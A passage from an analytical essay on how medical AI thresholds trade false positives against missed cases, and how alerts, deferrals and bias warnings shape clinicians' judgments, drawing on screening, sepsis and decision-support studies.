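Birch and colleagues consider six designs for breast screening and recommend two. In one, the AI estimates the risk and a clinician makes a recommendation that fits the patient's values. In the other, the AI makes this recommendation and the clinician can overturn it. They object to the familiar design in which the AI applies a fixed threshold and the clinician accepts or rejects the result, because a clinician who knows nothing about the patient's values can't take them into account. Patients would describe their values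 in a questionnaire, much as clients tell financial advisers how they feel about risk.

Birch and colleagues also surveyed patient-advocacy groups in the United States. Most respondents worried that a person or an algorithm might hide uncertainty about their scan from them, or deal with it without considering their preferences. People who join such groups may feel more strongly about this than other patients.

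The proposal's main weakness is that nobody knows how to measure these values well. Birch and colleagues acknowledge that answers may depend on how a question is worded, that many patients don't know what overdiagnosis is and that some have no preference. The choice between settings A and B depends on whether a woman would accept more than about 59 false positives to find one case. A questionnaire probably couldn't reliably distinguish a woman whose limit is 40 from one whose limit is 80. It might still identify women with extreme views in either direction, whom a common threshold serves worst.

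Another objection is that doctors can respect patients' values without special software. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* (2024) uses the term "machine paternalism" for systems that replace the patient's values with those of the programmers. Its example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranked cancer treatments by how much they lengthened life rather than by quality of life. But the paper argues that doctors can avoid the problem if they understand what a system is designed to optimize and discuss with patients what matters to them.

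Knowing a system's aim may not be enough, however. *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* describes Alice, who would accept the discomfort of chemotherapy if it let her live to see her granddaughter. An AI trained to maximise years of life might still recommend palliative care, because chemotherapy might not extend her life enough. Her doctor, Bob, knows what the AI was trained to do but still can't tell whether to follow its recommendation. A doctor who sees only a flag has a similar problem. She may know that the manufacturer tuned the system to miss very few cancers, but she can't apply the patient's threshold without the risk score, because the flag doesn't show whether this patient's risk is 2% or 60%.

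### The case for one public threshold

Birch and colleagues accept that software would still need a default threshold for patients who have no preference or don't want to state one. In a screening programme that invites hundreds of thousands of healthy people, most could easily fall into this group. Someone has to choose the default, and a public body can publish its reasons, hear objections and revise its decision.

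One reason not to leave the choice entirely to each patient is that the 594 additional false positives at setting A take up appointments and radiologists' time that other patients need. Anna's preference for a low threshold is a good reason to offer her a biopsy, but it can't determine how many biopsies everyone else should pay for. A common threshold also gives people with the same risk the same offer, regardless of how well they can argue for more.

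Fletcher and colleagues similarly hold that the balance between errors depends on a community's laws and ethical principles. They suggest that a test for strep throat should miss as few cases as possible, since the disease is mild and doctors routinely give antibiotics as a precaution. For HIV, clinics might prefer to avoid false positives because of the stigma and to limit their legal liability. But Pamova and colleagues consider high sensitivity crucial when a disease is contagious. For HIV, this favors avoiding false negatives, since someone with an undetected infection may go untreated and infect others. Both concerns are reasonable, and this kind of disagreement seems better suited to public debate than to a developer's private decision.

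A well-justified public threshold can still be wrong for people with unusual values, and it is hardest on those who would want follow-up at a lower risk. If a screening programme recalls women at a 2% risk, a woman who is recalled can decline the biopsy. But a woman with a 1.5% risk who would have wanted one gets a letter saying that all is well, and never learns that there was a decision to make. Giving women their scores on request would help, provided the letter mentioned that a score exists.

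### The case for choosing by capacity

A hospital may need to choose its own threshold because alerts are useful only if staff have time to act on them. At the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, clinical teams make this choice. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the hospital's machine learning programme shows a team the number of alerts, the share that are correct and the sensitivity at several thresholds. In the paper's hypothetical example, the system should flag 205 of 930 cases over ten months.

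| Threshold | Alerts | Correct alerts | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.586 | 72 | 39 | 166 |
| 0.192 | 494 | 154 | 51 |
| 0.182 | 520 | 162 | 43 |

Suppose the system predicts the risk of death and each alert recommends a consultation with a palliative care specialist. If there are few specialists, the team might choose the highest threshold and get about 7 alerts a month. Or the patients' usual doctors could check the alerts first and refer only some of the patients. The team could then manage about 49 alerts a month, but those doctors would have more work.

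Clinicians have a strong claim to be involved in the decision because they know better than a developer or a national committee what happens after an alert. But a threshold alone doesn't show whether they chose it on principle or because they lacked staff. Lowering the threshold from 0.586 to 0.192 would add 115 correct alerts and 307 false ones, or 2.7 false alerts for each correct one. A team that stays at 0.586 may believe that a correct alert isn't worth three false ones, or it may believe that one is worth twenty but have nobody to respond to the extra alerts.

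If a hospital chose the threshold because it lacks staff, the threshold also hides the shortage, because the 166 patients without an alert are not on any list, unlike patients waiting for a specialist. The hospital could prevent this by recording both the threshold it uses and the one it would choose with enough staff. Its managers could then compare the missed cases at each threshold to see how many more are missed because of the shortage.

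### Is it better to be safe than sorry?

Many people think a medical system should miss as little as possible, however many false alarms it raises. Goisauf, Cano Abadía and colleagues (2025) hold a moderate version of this view in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and the Future of Medical AI*, which followed a workshop with 14 academic experts. They argue that cancer screening needs high sensitivity, even if that means more false positives, because biopsies and other checks can correct these. They also accept that false positives can seriously affect patients, and that a tool for telling small liver tumours from other growths needs high specificity.

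A missed cancer is usually much worse than a false alarm, but the right setting depends on how much worse. Someone who thinks it is fifty times as bad should still prefer setting B to setting A. A hospital that always chose the setting that looked safer would end up flagging every patient.

Vickers and colleagues' prostate example shows how harmful that can be. They imagine men with a raised result on a blood test, 10% of whom have an aggressive cancer, and a further test with a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 90%. Suppose finding one aggressive cancer is worth nine unnecessary biopsies. Among 100 men, biopsies for everyone would find 10 cancers and include 90 unnecessary biopsies, for a net benefit of zero. Biopsies only for men with a positive second test would find 4 cancers and include 9 unnecessary biopsies, for a net benefit of 3. Using the second test is therefore better than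 biopsies for everyone, even though it misses six cancers in ten. Biopsies for everyone would be better for men who would accept more than about 13 unnecessary biopsies to find one aggressive cancer.

Follow-up tests also can't correct overdiagnosis, the detection of a real disease that would never have caused harm. When a biopsy confirms such a cancer, the hospital counts the case as a true positive. If the patient does well after treatment, she and her doctors may conclude that screening saved her life.

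Suppose that 3 of the 10 additional cases found at setting A are of this kind. Only 7 people can then benefit, so the 59.4 false positives per additional case become about 85 per person who benefits. This figure leaves out the harm of treating the other three people unnecessarily. A programme that accepts up to 70 false positives for each additional case would choose A if it counted all 10 cases, but B if it counted only the 7. Vickers and colleagues avoid the problem by counting only aggressive prostate cancers as disease, but this requires doctors to be able to tell which cancers are dangerous.

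Aiming for a low miss rate can do harm even when the disease is an emergency. Stewart, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Applications of machine learning to undifferentiated chest pain in the emergency department*, point out that most emergency patients with chest pain do not have a heart attack or a related condition. They cite an estimate by Kline and colleagues that trying to miss fewer than 2% of cases may do more harm than good. Additional tests produce some false positives, which lead to further investigations, and if a patient's risk is low enough, those investigations are more dangerous than sending her home.

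The 2% is an estimate that depends on how dangerous the follow-up tests are, and safer tests would justify a lower miss rate. It also matters whether the percentage is a share of all heart attacks or of the patients classed as low risk. Stewart and colleagues describe a machine learning tool by Than and colleagues that, at one threshold, missed 2.2% of heart attacks, though only 0.3% of the patients it classed as low risk were having one. A hospital that promised a miss rate below 2% would meet that target with this tool by the second figure but not by the first.

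### When groups differ

A single threshold can affect groups of patients differently. Suppose a disease is four times as common in one group as in another, and the scores are well calibrated in both. With one threshold, people at the same risk get the same follow-up, but a larger share of healthy people in the higher-risk group will usually get false alarms. The hospital could equalise the false alarm rates by raising the threshold for that group, but it would then deny some of its members follow-up that it offers to people at the same risk in the other group.

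Treating equal risks equally seems better here. The treatment threshold depends on the harm and benefit of treatment, and neither changes with how many other members of a patient's group are ill. A different threshold would make sense if the harm or benefit differed, for example because frail patients tolerate surgery badly.

If the scores are better calibrated for one group than another, a single threshold treats equal risks differently. A score of 2% might mean a real risk of 2% in men and 4% in women. The hospital then needs to correct the scores or set a different threshold for each group, though either correction can go wrong. Yan and colleagues mention separate thresholds as an option. They can compare their systems' performance by sex, age and neighbourhood income, but not by race or ethnicity, because their hospital's records don't contain that information.

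The hardest case is a system that is worse at telling ill from healthy people in one group, a disadvantage that only a better system would remove. Fletcher and colleagues explain that no single threshold is then best for both groups. For example, a sensitivity of 90% might come with a specificity of 90% in one group and 80% in the other. If the hospital insists on equal sensitivity, healthy people in the second group are twice as likely to get a false alarm, but if it insists on equal specificity, the system misses a larger share of that group's ill people.

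*Ethics of AI in Medicine* lists four responses to unjust differences in performance. Developers can improve the training data. Hospitals can tell patients how the system performs for their group and let them decide, exclude the group, or use the system anyway if it is good enough for everyone. Letting patients decide requires performance figures for their group. For DermAssist, Google's app for skin conditions, only 46 of 16,530 training samples and one of 4,146 validation samples came from people with the darkest skin type. One sample is almost useless for estimating sensitivity, so these patients could not have made an informed choice.

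### Who sets the threshold now?

Hospitals often use whatever threshold the manufacturer has chosen. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* (Ardalı Düzgün, Taşçı and colleagues, 2026) compared two commercial tools, from "vendor A" and "vendor B", at their default thresholds on 1,707 chest X-rays from a hospital in Ankara, using CT scans to check the results.

| Patients with or without the finding | Vendor A | Vendor B |
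|---|---|---|
| Lung nodule: sensitivity | 76.9% | 46.3% |
| Lung nodule: specificity | 90.3% | 95.3% |
| Fluid around the lung: sensitivity | 91.3% | 60.5% |
| Fluid around the lung: specificity | 87.1% | 95.5% |

Vendor A's tool misses far fewer nodules than vendor B's but flags about twice as many people without one. For a collapsed lung, the pattern is the opposite. Vendor B's tool found 17 of the 20 cases and vendor A's found 12, but only 4% of vendor B's flags were correct, compared with 38% of vendor A's. Vendor B's tool therefore raised between 70 and 90 more false flags for each additional case it found, although with only 20 cases, the difference in sensitivity could be due to chance. The tools differ in their training data as well as their thresholds, so not every difference reflects a deliberate choice. Still, a hospital that buys either tool gets a particular balance of false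 positives and false negatives for each disease, probably without having discussed any of them.

Ardalı Düzgün and colleagues could not tune the two tools to their own hospital, because scores and adjustable thresholds were not available for both. They argue that no single setting is best. An emergency department where a doctor can check each flag quickly may want high sensitivity, while an outpatient clinic with few ill patients may want to avoid needless scans. A hospital that uses the same fixed tool in both places can't meet both needs.

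A manufacturer has one good argument for a fixed threshold. It has tested the product at that setting, and a hospital that moves the threshold no longer knows what error rates to expect. A small hospital may not see enough cases to find out. But the manufacturer doesn't know how common the disease is at each hospital, what follow-up is available or what the patients want. It could address both concerns by testing several settings and publishing, for each one, the number of additional false positives per additional case detected.

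Who should choose among those settings depends on the decision. In a screening programme, a public body has the best claim to set the default, because the burdens are shared and most people will never state a preference. It should say how many false positives it would accept to find one case, so that others can object. When a doctor is discussing a biopsy or a treatment with one patient, the patient's threshold should take priority, and the doctor needs to see the system's score to apply it. Hospitals will sometimes lack the staff to follow the default or the patient's threshold, and they should say so when that is the reason for departing from them.

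## How does the choice of errors change the clinician's own judgment?

The comparison of settings A and B in the previous section counted only the software's errors. Patient outcomes also depend on the clinician, who may catch a case the software missed or dismiss one it flagged. A hospital can't work out the combined result from the software's accuracy and the clinician's accuracy alone.

### Why two accuracy figures are not enough

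Suppose an AI system misses 10 of 100 ill patients, and a radiologist who reads the same scans without the AI misses 20. The hospital follows up every patient either one flags. If the radiologist's errors are independent of the AI's, she catches 8 of the 10 patients it missed, and together they miss 2.

But her errors may not be independent of the AI's. Together they could miss anywhere from 0 patients, if none of the AI's 10 misses are among her 20, to 10, if all of them are. A small tumour hidden behind a rib is hard for both to see, so the true number is probably above 2. In the Madrid study, doctors who could not see the AI's wrong suggestion still made the same mistake in about 40% of cases.

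This overlap exists even if the radiologist never sees the AI's output. Seeing it can also change her catch rate. If the absence of a flag lowers her catch rate among the AI's misses from 80% to 40%, the pair misses 6 patients instead of 2. If she can also overrule flags and dismisses 9 of the 90 correct ones, the pair misses 15, compared with 10 for the AI alone.

When people decide worse with a computer's help, a common explanation is over-reliance, as Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, note. Yet a radiologist has a good reason to relax somewhat when the AI flags nothing. In the screening example from the first section, 1% of all the people are ill, but only 10 of the 8,920 without a flag are, or about 0.1%. Bayes' theorem shows how much this should affect her:

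$$\text{odds after reading} = \text{odds before reading} \times \text{strength of the evidence}$$

The strength of the evidence is how many times more common a finding is in ill people than in healthy ones. Suppose the clinician recalls anyone whose risk is above 5%, or odds of 5 to 95. Without the AI, the odds before reading are 1 to 99, so a finding must be at least 5.2 times more common in ill people to justify a recall. If the AI has raised no flag, the odds before reading are 10 to 8,910, and the finding must be at least 47 times more common. She should therefore recall a woman with a faint shadow of strength 10 if there is no AI, but not if the AI has flagged nothing.

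So some of the drop in her catch rate may come from good reasoning. But the calculation assumes that the AI is as likely to miss a tumour with a faint shadow as any other tumour. If the AI tends to miss faint shadows, the absence of a flag is weak evidence about them, and she should look almost as hard as before. Few clinicians know their software's weaknesses that well. And even if she reasons perfectly, she will catch fewer of the AI's misses than the 80% the hospital counted on.

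### Compliance and reliance

Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways of depending on an alarm. Compliance is acting when the system alerts, and reliance is relaxing when it is silent. (Reliance is narrower here than in "appropriate reliance", which covers both.) On this account, false alarms should make people comply less, and misses should make them rely less. If the two effects were separate, a developer who lowered a threshold could expect clinicians to take flags less seriously but treat unflagged cases as before.

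*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge, and pressed a key if the gauge left its safe range. These failures occurred in 40 of the 80 scored trials. One group had no aid, and a second had an aid that never erred. The third group's aid raised 32 false alarms but missed no failures, while the fourth group's aid missed 32 failures but raised no false alarms. Both imperfect aids were therefore right in 60% of trials, and the researchers told the students which kind of error to expect.

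| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid prone to false alarms | Aid prone to misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to tell failures from normal readings (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Average response time to a failure | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Average response time after a correct alarm | – | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |

The measure d′ is zero for someone who guesses and rises as false alarms and misses become rarer. Students whose aid was prone to false alarms did significantly worse than students with no aid. They also took more than four times as long to respond to a correct alarm as students whose aid was prone to misses, presumably because they checked the gauge first. They accepted 93% of correct alarms, while students with the miss-prone aid accepted 100%.

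Misses reduced reliance but had no detectable effect on compliance, as Meyer's account predicts. False alarms reduced both. Even while no alarm was sounding, students whose aid was prone to false alarms did worse at the joystick task than those with a perfect aid. They apparently kept looking at the gauge, although the aid was always right when it was silent. An earlier eye-tracking study by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, found a similar shift in gaze. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms may damage trust in the whole system because they are so noticeable, whereas a miss can go unnoticed.

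Each group had only about eight students. They caught 95% of the failures that the miss-prone aid had overlooked, but they knew that it overlooked most failures, and a coloured screen showed them after every trial whether they had been right. A radiologist whose software misses one cancer in a thousand scans has neither advantage. I expect false alarms to reduce her compliance much as they reduced the students', but I don't expect misses she never hears about to reduce her reliance.

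The students' extra checks of the gauge counted as a drawback because they took attention away from the joystick. The same distrust could be useful for a radiologist who has to read the unflagged scans anyway.

### Alert fatigue and the sepsis model

In hospitals, low compliance is usually called alert fatigue. Staff may face many false alerts. In the 2021 evaluation by Wong, Otles and colleagues, the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model gave about seven false alerts for each correct one, yet missed two thirds of sepsis cases. A different threshold could have reduced either the misses or the false alerts, but it would have increased the other.

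Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. The new version uses a different kind of model, which hospitals can train on their own patients' records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions in 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems, using thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases. Of the patients the new version flagged, 13% to 26% had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% of those the old version flagged.

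These percentages count each patient once, which is how many researchers evaluate such models, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. But the model recalculates its score every 15 minutes and can raise alerts repeatedly for the same patient. If staff responded to every score above the threshold, they would have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within 12 hours. Wong and colleagues found that a hospital could cut the total substantially by suppressing repeat alerts for eight hours, but most of the remaining alerts would still be false.

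The score threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare. A hospital that copied another's threshold could have a very different balance of errors, and a nurse who changed jobs would have to relearn how much to trust an alert.

The absence of an alert can also mislead. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet. Across the four systems, between 10% and 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria for it during that period, so these patients had no usable score before they became septic. A nurse waiting for an alert may see no difference between them and patients with low scores.

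Wong and colleagues measured the number of alerts, but not how many of them staff ignored. A dismissed alert is also not always a sign of fatigue. If one alert in 30 precedes sepsis, a nurse who checks the patient and decides to do nothing will usually be right, but there is a danger that she will stop checking patients when she gets an alert.

### When the system declines to answer

If wrong outputs mislead clinicians, one remedy is selective prediction, in which the system withholds outputs it estimates are likely to be wrong and tells the user that it has done so. Researchers have mostly evaluated it in simulations, which assume that a clinician who gets no prediction decides as she would have without AI. The same assumption gave a figure of 2 missed patients instead of 6.

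Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested the assumption with 259 hospital clinicians. As in the group's 2023 study, the cases were patients with acute respiratory failure, which could be caused by any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). Each clinician assessed three cases without AI and then six with it. For 125 clinicians, the AI always showed a score for all three diseases. For the other 134, it withheld some scores and displayed the message "the model defers to you".

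The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which scores to withhold, so the system hid every wrong prediction and only a few correct ones. No real system could separate wrong predictions from correct ones so well. Before they could continue, clinicians in the second group also had to confirm that a withheld score meant the patient might or might not have the disease.

The table covers only the decisions for which the AI's prediction was wrong or withheld, or would have been.

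| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment given to patients who did not need it | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Treatment not given to patients who needed it | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| False positive diagnoses | 28% | 44% | 21% |
| False negative diagnoses | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Withholding the predictions eliminated nearly all of the additional unnecessary treatment but none of the additional undertreatment. Among 100 patients who needed a treatment, clinicians failed to give it to 42 when the AI deferred, 41 when they saw its wrong predictions, and 31 when there was no AI. The difference between deferral and no AI was statistically significant. So a hospital choosing between showing and hiding bad predictions should still hide them, but it can't expect its clinicians to decide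 as they would without the AI.

The evidence for undertreatment has some weaknesses. Diagnostic accuracy, the main outcome the researchers had chosen in advance, recovered almost completely. The rise in false negative diagnoses was not statistically significant. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or haste may have contributed to later errors. The treatment figures come from separate statistical models and don't quite agree. With error rates of 41% and 42%, clinicians should have been right in about 58% of decisions, not the reported 55%.

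Still, both kinds of false negative moved in the same direction. When the AI deferred, clinicians made fewer false positive diagnoses and more false negative ones than they did without AI. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the missing score as a mild sign that the patient didn't have the disease, despite the confirmation they had to give. They also suggest that the diseases with a visible score came to mind more easily. For example, a clinician who sees a high score for heart failure and none for pneumonia may treat the heart failure and consider the diagnosis complete.

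Clinicians also learn from most alert systems that no message means no problem. That assumption could be badly wrong with a real system, which would typically withhold a prediction when it was uncertain, for example when the patient's estimated risk was between 30% and 70%. If only 10% of patients have the disease, a patient in that range is much more likely than average to be ill, so a withheld prediction should make the clinician more suspicious.

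Among clinicians who had used decision support before, the rate of undertreatment was 2 percentage points higher with deferral than without AI, compared with 13 points higher among the others. Experience with decision support may teach people what a deferral means, but the experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians, and the researchers did not test the difference for significance. When the AI deferred, nurse practitioners and physician assistants recovered more of their lost accuracy than physicians did, but undertreatment rose by about the same amount in both groups.

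Deferral did harm only on the questions the AI left to clinicians, who still used its good predictions elsewhere. On questions where the predictions were mostly right and both systems showed them, treatment accuracy was 76% without AI, 81% with the ordinary system and 83% with the deferring system.

### Picking up the system's bias

A system's errors can also influence judgments that clinicians make before they see its advice. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) studied this with 46 members of the public, who used two AI systems to decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. They had trained one system on equal numbers of cases of each disease and the other mostly on dengue cases. This class imbalance made the second system prone to false positives for dengue.

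Participants assessed 60 patients with each system, answering once before the advice and once after it. The researchers selected the cases so that each system was right exactly half the time. They also told participants that colds were extremely common and that Europe had recorded only six locally acquired cases of dengue. People who give too little weight to how common a condition is show base rate neglect.

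Participants noticed that something was wrong with the dengue-prone system. When their first answer was wrong and the system's advice was right, they switched only 12% of the time, compared with 55% for the balanced system. When they were right and the system was wrong, they kept their answer 75% of the time, compared with 58% for the balanced system. A system that leans heavily toward one kind of error can therefore lose its users' trust even when its advice is right.

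Participants still picked up the system's bias. Advice from the dengue-prone system raised their odds of choosing dengue over a cold by more than half, while advice from the balanced system lowered them by about a fifth. Over the 60 cases, the answers they gave before seeing any advice also shifted toward dengue if they were using the dengue-prone system, and away from it if they were using the balanced one.

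If clinicians react in the same way, even an opinion formed before the AI's output appears is not fully independent, because earlier outputs have shaped it. But the participants were lay people who had little knowledge to weigh against the advice, and the researchers added the analysis of changes over time after registering their plan. Von Felten and colleagues also conclude that participants did not neglect the base rate of dengue at the start. That seems generous, because participants chose dengue about 63 times for every 100 times they chose a cold, even though they had just read that dengue was very rare.

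### What a threshold chosen for the model alone leaves out

At setting A, which has the lower threshold, the screening system flags 90 of 100 ill people. At setting B, it flags 80 but produces 594 fewer false positives. Suppose the radiologist catches 40% of the ill people the system misses at either setting. If she also accepts every correct flag, she finds 94 ill people at A and 88 at B. Her total is therefore 6 higher at A, while the system's total alone is 10 higher.

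That advantage disappears if the additional false positives make her slightly less compliant. If she accepted correct flags at the students' rates, 93% for the aid prone to false alarms and 100% for the other, the pair would find 87.7 people at A and 88 at B. The hospital would follow up hundreds more false flags at A without finding anyone extra. Real radiologists are unlikely to accept every correct flag at B, where five flags in six are still false, but the advantage still disappears if their acceptance rate is about seven percentage points lower at A than at B.

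Frequent false flags could also have the opposite effect, leading her to distrust the system and search the unflagged scans more carefully. If her catch rate there rose from 40% to 80%, the pair would find 4 more people at A, restoring more than half of the lost advantage.

The net benefit calculation in the previous section applies to a clinician and system together only if it uses the true and false positives that remain after the clinician has decided. To measure these, clinicians have to read cases with the flags visible, at each threshold under consideration and with a realistic share of healthy patients, since the threshold and that share both affect how far they trust a flag or its absence. A developer can't get the same numbers by running the software on stored scans. If the system can defer, the test also has to include deferrals and count the ill patients whom clinicians then leave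 untreated.

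## What happens when clinicians correct for a bias they know about?

Before using a system, clinicians sometimes learn from a warning label, an article or a colleague that its scores are too low for a certain group. When they then see a patient from that group, they mentally raise the score. Whether this helps the patient depends on how far they raise it.

Suppose a model gives a patient a 10% risk of a disease, and tests have shown that it understates the odds of the disease in her group by a factor of 1.5. A risk of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by 1.5 gives odds of 1.5 to 9, or 1 to 6, which is a risk of 14.3%. A correction should remove the bias and do nothing more, so here it should add 4.3 percentage points.

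Suppose a model gives a score of 10%, and doctors know that the true odds are 1.5 times the model's odds. The correct score is about 14%, so a doctor who raises it to 12% has undercorrected and one who doubles it to 20% has overcompensated. Doubling the score multiplies the odds by 2.25, from 1:9 to 1:4.

A doctor can also end up at 20% even if she judges the size of the bias correctly. If the developer has already recalibrated the model, the screen shows 14.3%. If she remembers the old warning and multiplies the odds by 1.5 again, she gets 20%. In this double correction, the developer and the doctor each correct by the right amount, but the result is as wrong as if she had doubled the original score.

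| What the doctor does | Her estimate | Treatment if it starts at 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the original score | 10% | No |
| Undercorrects | 12% | No |
| Corrects by the right amount | 14.3% | No |
| Doubles the original score | 20% | Yes |
| Corrects a score the developer has already corrected | 20% | Yes |

If treatment starts at a risk of 15%, this patient gets it only because of overcompensation. Undercorrection does no harm here, since 12% and the correct figure of 14.3% are both below the threshold. If treatment started at 13%, undercorrection would deny her treatment she should have, and overcompensation would do no harm.

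Double correction has the same effect as lowering the treatment threshold for one group. A doctor who multiplies correct odds by 1.5 and treats at 15% ends up treating everyone in the group whose risk is above 10.5%. By the formula from the section on thresholds, a 15% threshold implies that a missed case is 5.7 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. The doctor is acting as if it were 8.5 times as bad, although nobody decided that this group's missed cases should count for more.

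A doctor can easily correct a score that has already been corrected, because it looks the same either way. Warnings about a bias also tend to stay in circulation after the software version they describe has been replaced. Some clinical formulas already include a correction the doctor may not know about, in the form of a term for the patient's race. She won't learn much from experience either. Among patients she puts at 20% risk, 14.3% would turn out to be ill, and she would need to know the outcomes of about 300 of them to tell the two rates apart reliably.

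Even a doctor who knows the size of the bias can misapply the correction. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 adds 4.3 points to a score of 10% but 10 points to a score of 50%. If she has learned to "add about four points", she will undercorrect for patients with scores near 50%.

### What raising the scores can't repair

The correction works in this example because the model ranks the group's patients in the right order and underestimates all their odds by the same factor. Multiplying those odds by 1.5 makes every score accurate, so the treatment threshold works as intended.

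Multiplying the odds doesn't help when a model separates ill from healthy people less well in one group, the harder problem from the section on thresholds. Suppose the group has 1,000 members, 100 of them ill, and the model's sensitivity and specificity are both 80%. It misses 20 ill people and flags 180 healthy ones. A doctor who has heard that the model "performs worse" in this group might raise all of the group's scores. If that raised sensitivity to 90% and lowered specificity to 65%, the model would miss 10 ill people and flag 315 healthy ones.

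She has removed 10 false negatives and added 135 false positives, without making the model any better at distinguishing ill patients from healthy ones. Raising every score by the same factor leaves the patients in the same order, so an ill patient who ranked below a healthy one still does. Accepting the extra false positives to avoid those false negatives might be worthwhile, but if so, it was already worthwhile before anyone mentioned bias.

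She also can't tell from "performs worse" which way to correct. The scores may be too extreme, so that patients scored at 5% have a true risk of 8% and those scored at 40% have a true risk of 25%. Raising all the scores would make the low ones more accurate and the high ones less accurate. It would be more sensible to give the score less weight and look for other evidence, such as another test.

An average correction can also be wrong for every patient. Suppose the model understates risk because it relies on past diagnoses, and half of the group saw doctors too rarely to have any on record. Among patients scored at 10%, those with full records have a risk of 10%, and those without have a risk of 18.6%. The average is 14.3%, so multiplying the odds by 1.5 is right for the group, although no patient in it has that risk. If treatment starts at 15%, half of these patients should get it, but a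 doctor who applies the average correction treats none of them. Knowing why the model is biased would help her more than knowing the exact size of the bias, because she could then check whether the reason applies to each patient.

### How people decide how much to correct

The psychologists Duane Wegener and Richard Petty developed the flexible correction model, the best-known account of how people correct their own judgments. According to the model, people correct when they suspect that something has biased them and have the motivation and mental capacity to correct for it. They can't observe the bias directly, so they rely on their beliefs about its direction and size, and adjust in the opposite direction.

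A clinician's theory of the bias may be wrong. In *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment* (1995), Wegener and Petty reported that people corrected in opposite directions depending on which way they thought they had been influenced. A correction overshoots if the person overestimates the bias, creates a bias if there was none, and worsens the original error if she has the direction wrong. In the example, a doctor who believed that the model overstated the odds by a factor of 1.5 would lower the score from 10% to 6.9%, when the right figure is 14.3%.

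A warning should therefore include the direction and size of the bias and the software version it applies to. A warning such as "This model may be less accurate in some groups" gives a doctor a reason to correct but leaves her to guess by how much. The account also implies that a doctor at the end of a long shift may not correct at all, even if she remembers the warning.

Wegener and Petty studied everyday judgments, such as how people rate one thing just after rating another. Correcting a risk score is somewhat different because the bias is in the software and someone else may have measured it. That should make it easier to correct by the right amount, provided whoever measured the bias shares the figure.

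### Telling people that a model is biased

In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) tested what people do when they learn that a model is biased. Their 350 participants, recruited online in the United States, judged whether loan applicants would repay on time. The model was biased against women. Of the ten applicants each participant saw first, the model predicted that three of the five men but only two of the five women would repay on time.

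The researchers then told participants about the bias and explained that a lender should accept the disadvantaged group at no less than 80% of the other group's rate. The model accepted them at about 65% of that rate. Participants then judged ten more applicants. Some participants also saw a chart for each applicant showing how much each feature, such as occupation or gender, had contributed to the prediction.

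After participants learned about the bias, acceptance of women rose by 6 percentage points among those who saw the applicant's gender but no chart. With 51 people in the group, this rise was not statistically significant. Among participants who had the chart, acceptance of women rose by 8 points, which was significant.

In this study, a false negative is a good borrower whom the participant rejects, and a false positive is a late payer whom the participant accepts. With the chart, false negatives fell by 5 points and false positives rose by 5, while accuracy barely changed. Participants had become more lenient toward women in general but no better at telling which women would repay.

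The 8 points also look less impressive because the disclosure mostly undid harm that the chart had caused. Before the disclosure, participants with the chart accepted 13 points fewer women than participants without it, even though they were more likely to call the model unfair. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the chart helped people to rationalise the model's predictions. Participants who had both the chart and the disclosure made decisions that did not differ significantly from those of participants who had neither.

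Some participants deferred to the model even after they knew about its bias. One wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". In another version of the experiment, participants saw the applicant's university instead of their gender, and the model marked down women's colleges. One participant who had learned about both the bias and the colleges changed their answer for a women's college applicant from "complete" to "late", because the chart showed more negatives than positives. Without the college's contribution, the positives would have outweighed the negatives.

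Other participants wanted to correct for the bias but didn't know how. Some couldn't remember which colleges were for women. Many who recognised the bias chose "neutral", which the researchers counted as agreeing with the model, so the results probably overstate somewhat how much people deferred to it. A clinician who is unsure about a biased score might order another test, but these participants had no such option.

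The experiment can't show whether anyone corrected by the right amount. To imitate data shaped by past prejudice, the researchers added gender to real loan records so that 40% of the women and 60% of the men repaid on time. Their accuracy estimates treat this difference as real, so a participant who accepted men and women equally often would be counted as making more mistakes, even though she would do well by the 80% rule. Similarly, if a hospital's records show less disease in a group because doctors failed to diagnose it, the hospital can't calculate the right correction from those records. Every participant also learned about the bias, leaving no comparison group, so practice may account for some of the change between the two sets of applicants.

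### Showing the bias next to each decision

Goyal's participants had to remember what they had learned. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, instead displayed the bias next to each recommendation. Their 48 non-expert participants decided whether to grant prisoners parole. They decided alone, with advice from a supposed AI, and with the advice plus a chart showing how strongly the AI was biased and against which ethnic group. The researchers made up the charts and the advice, which was right half the time.

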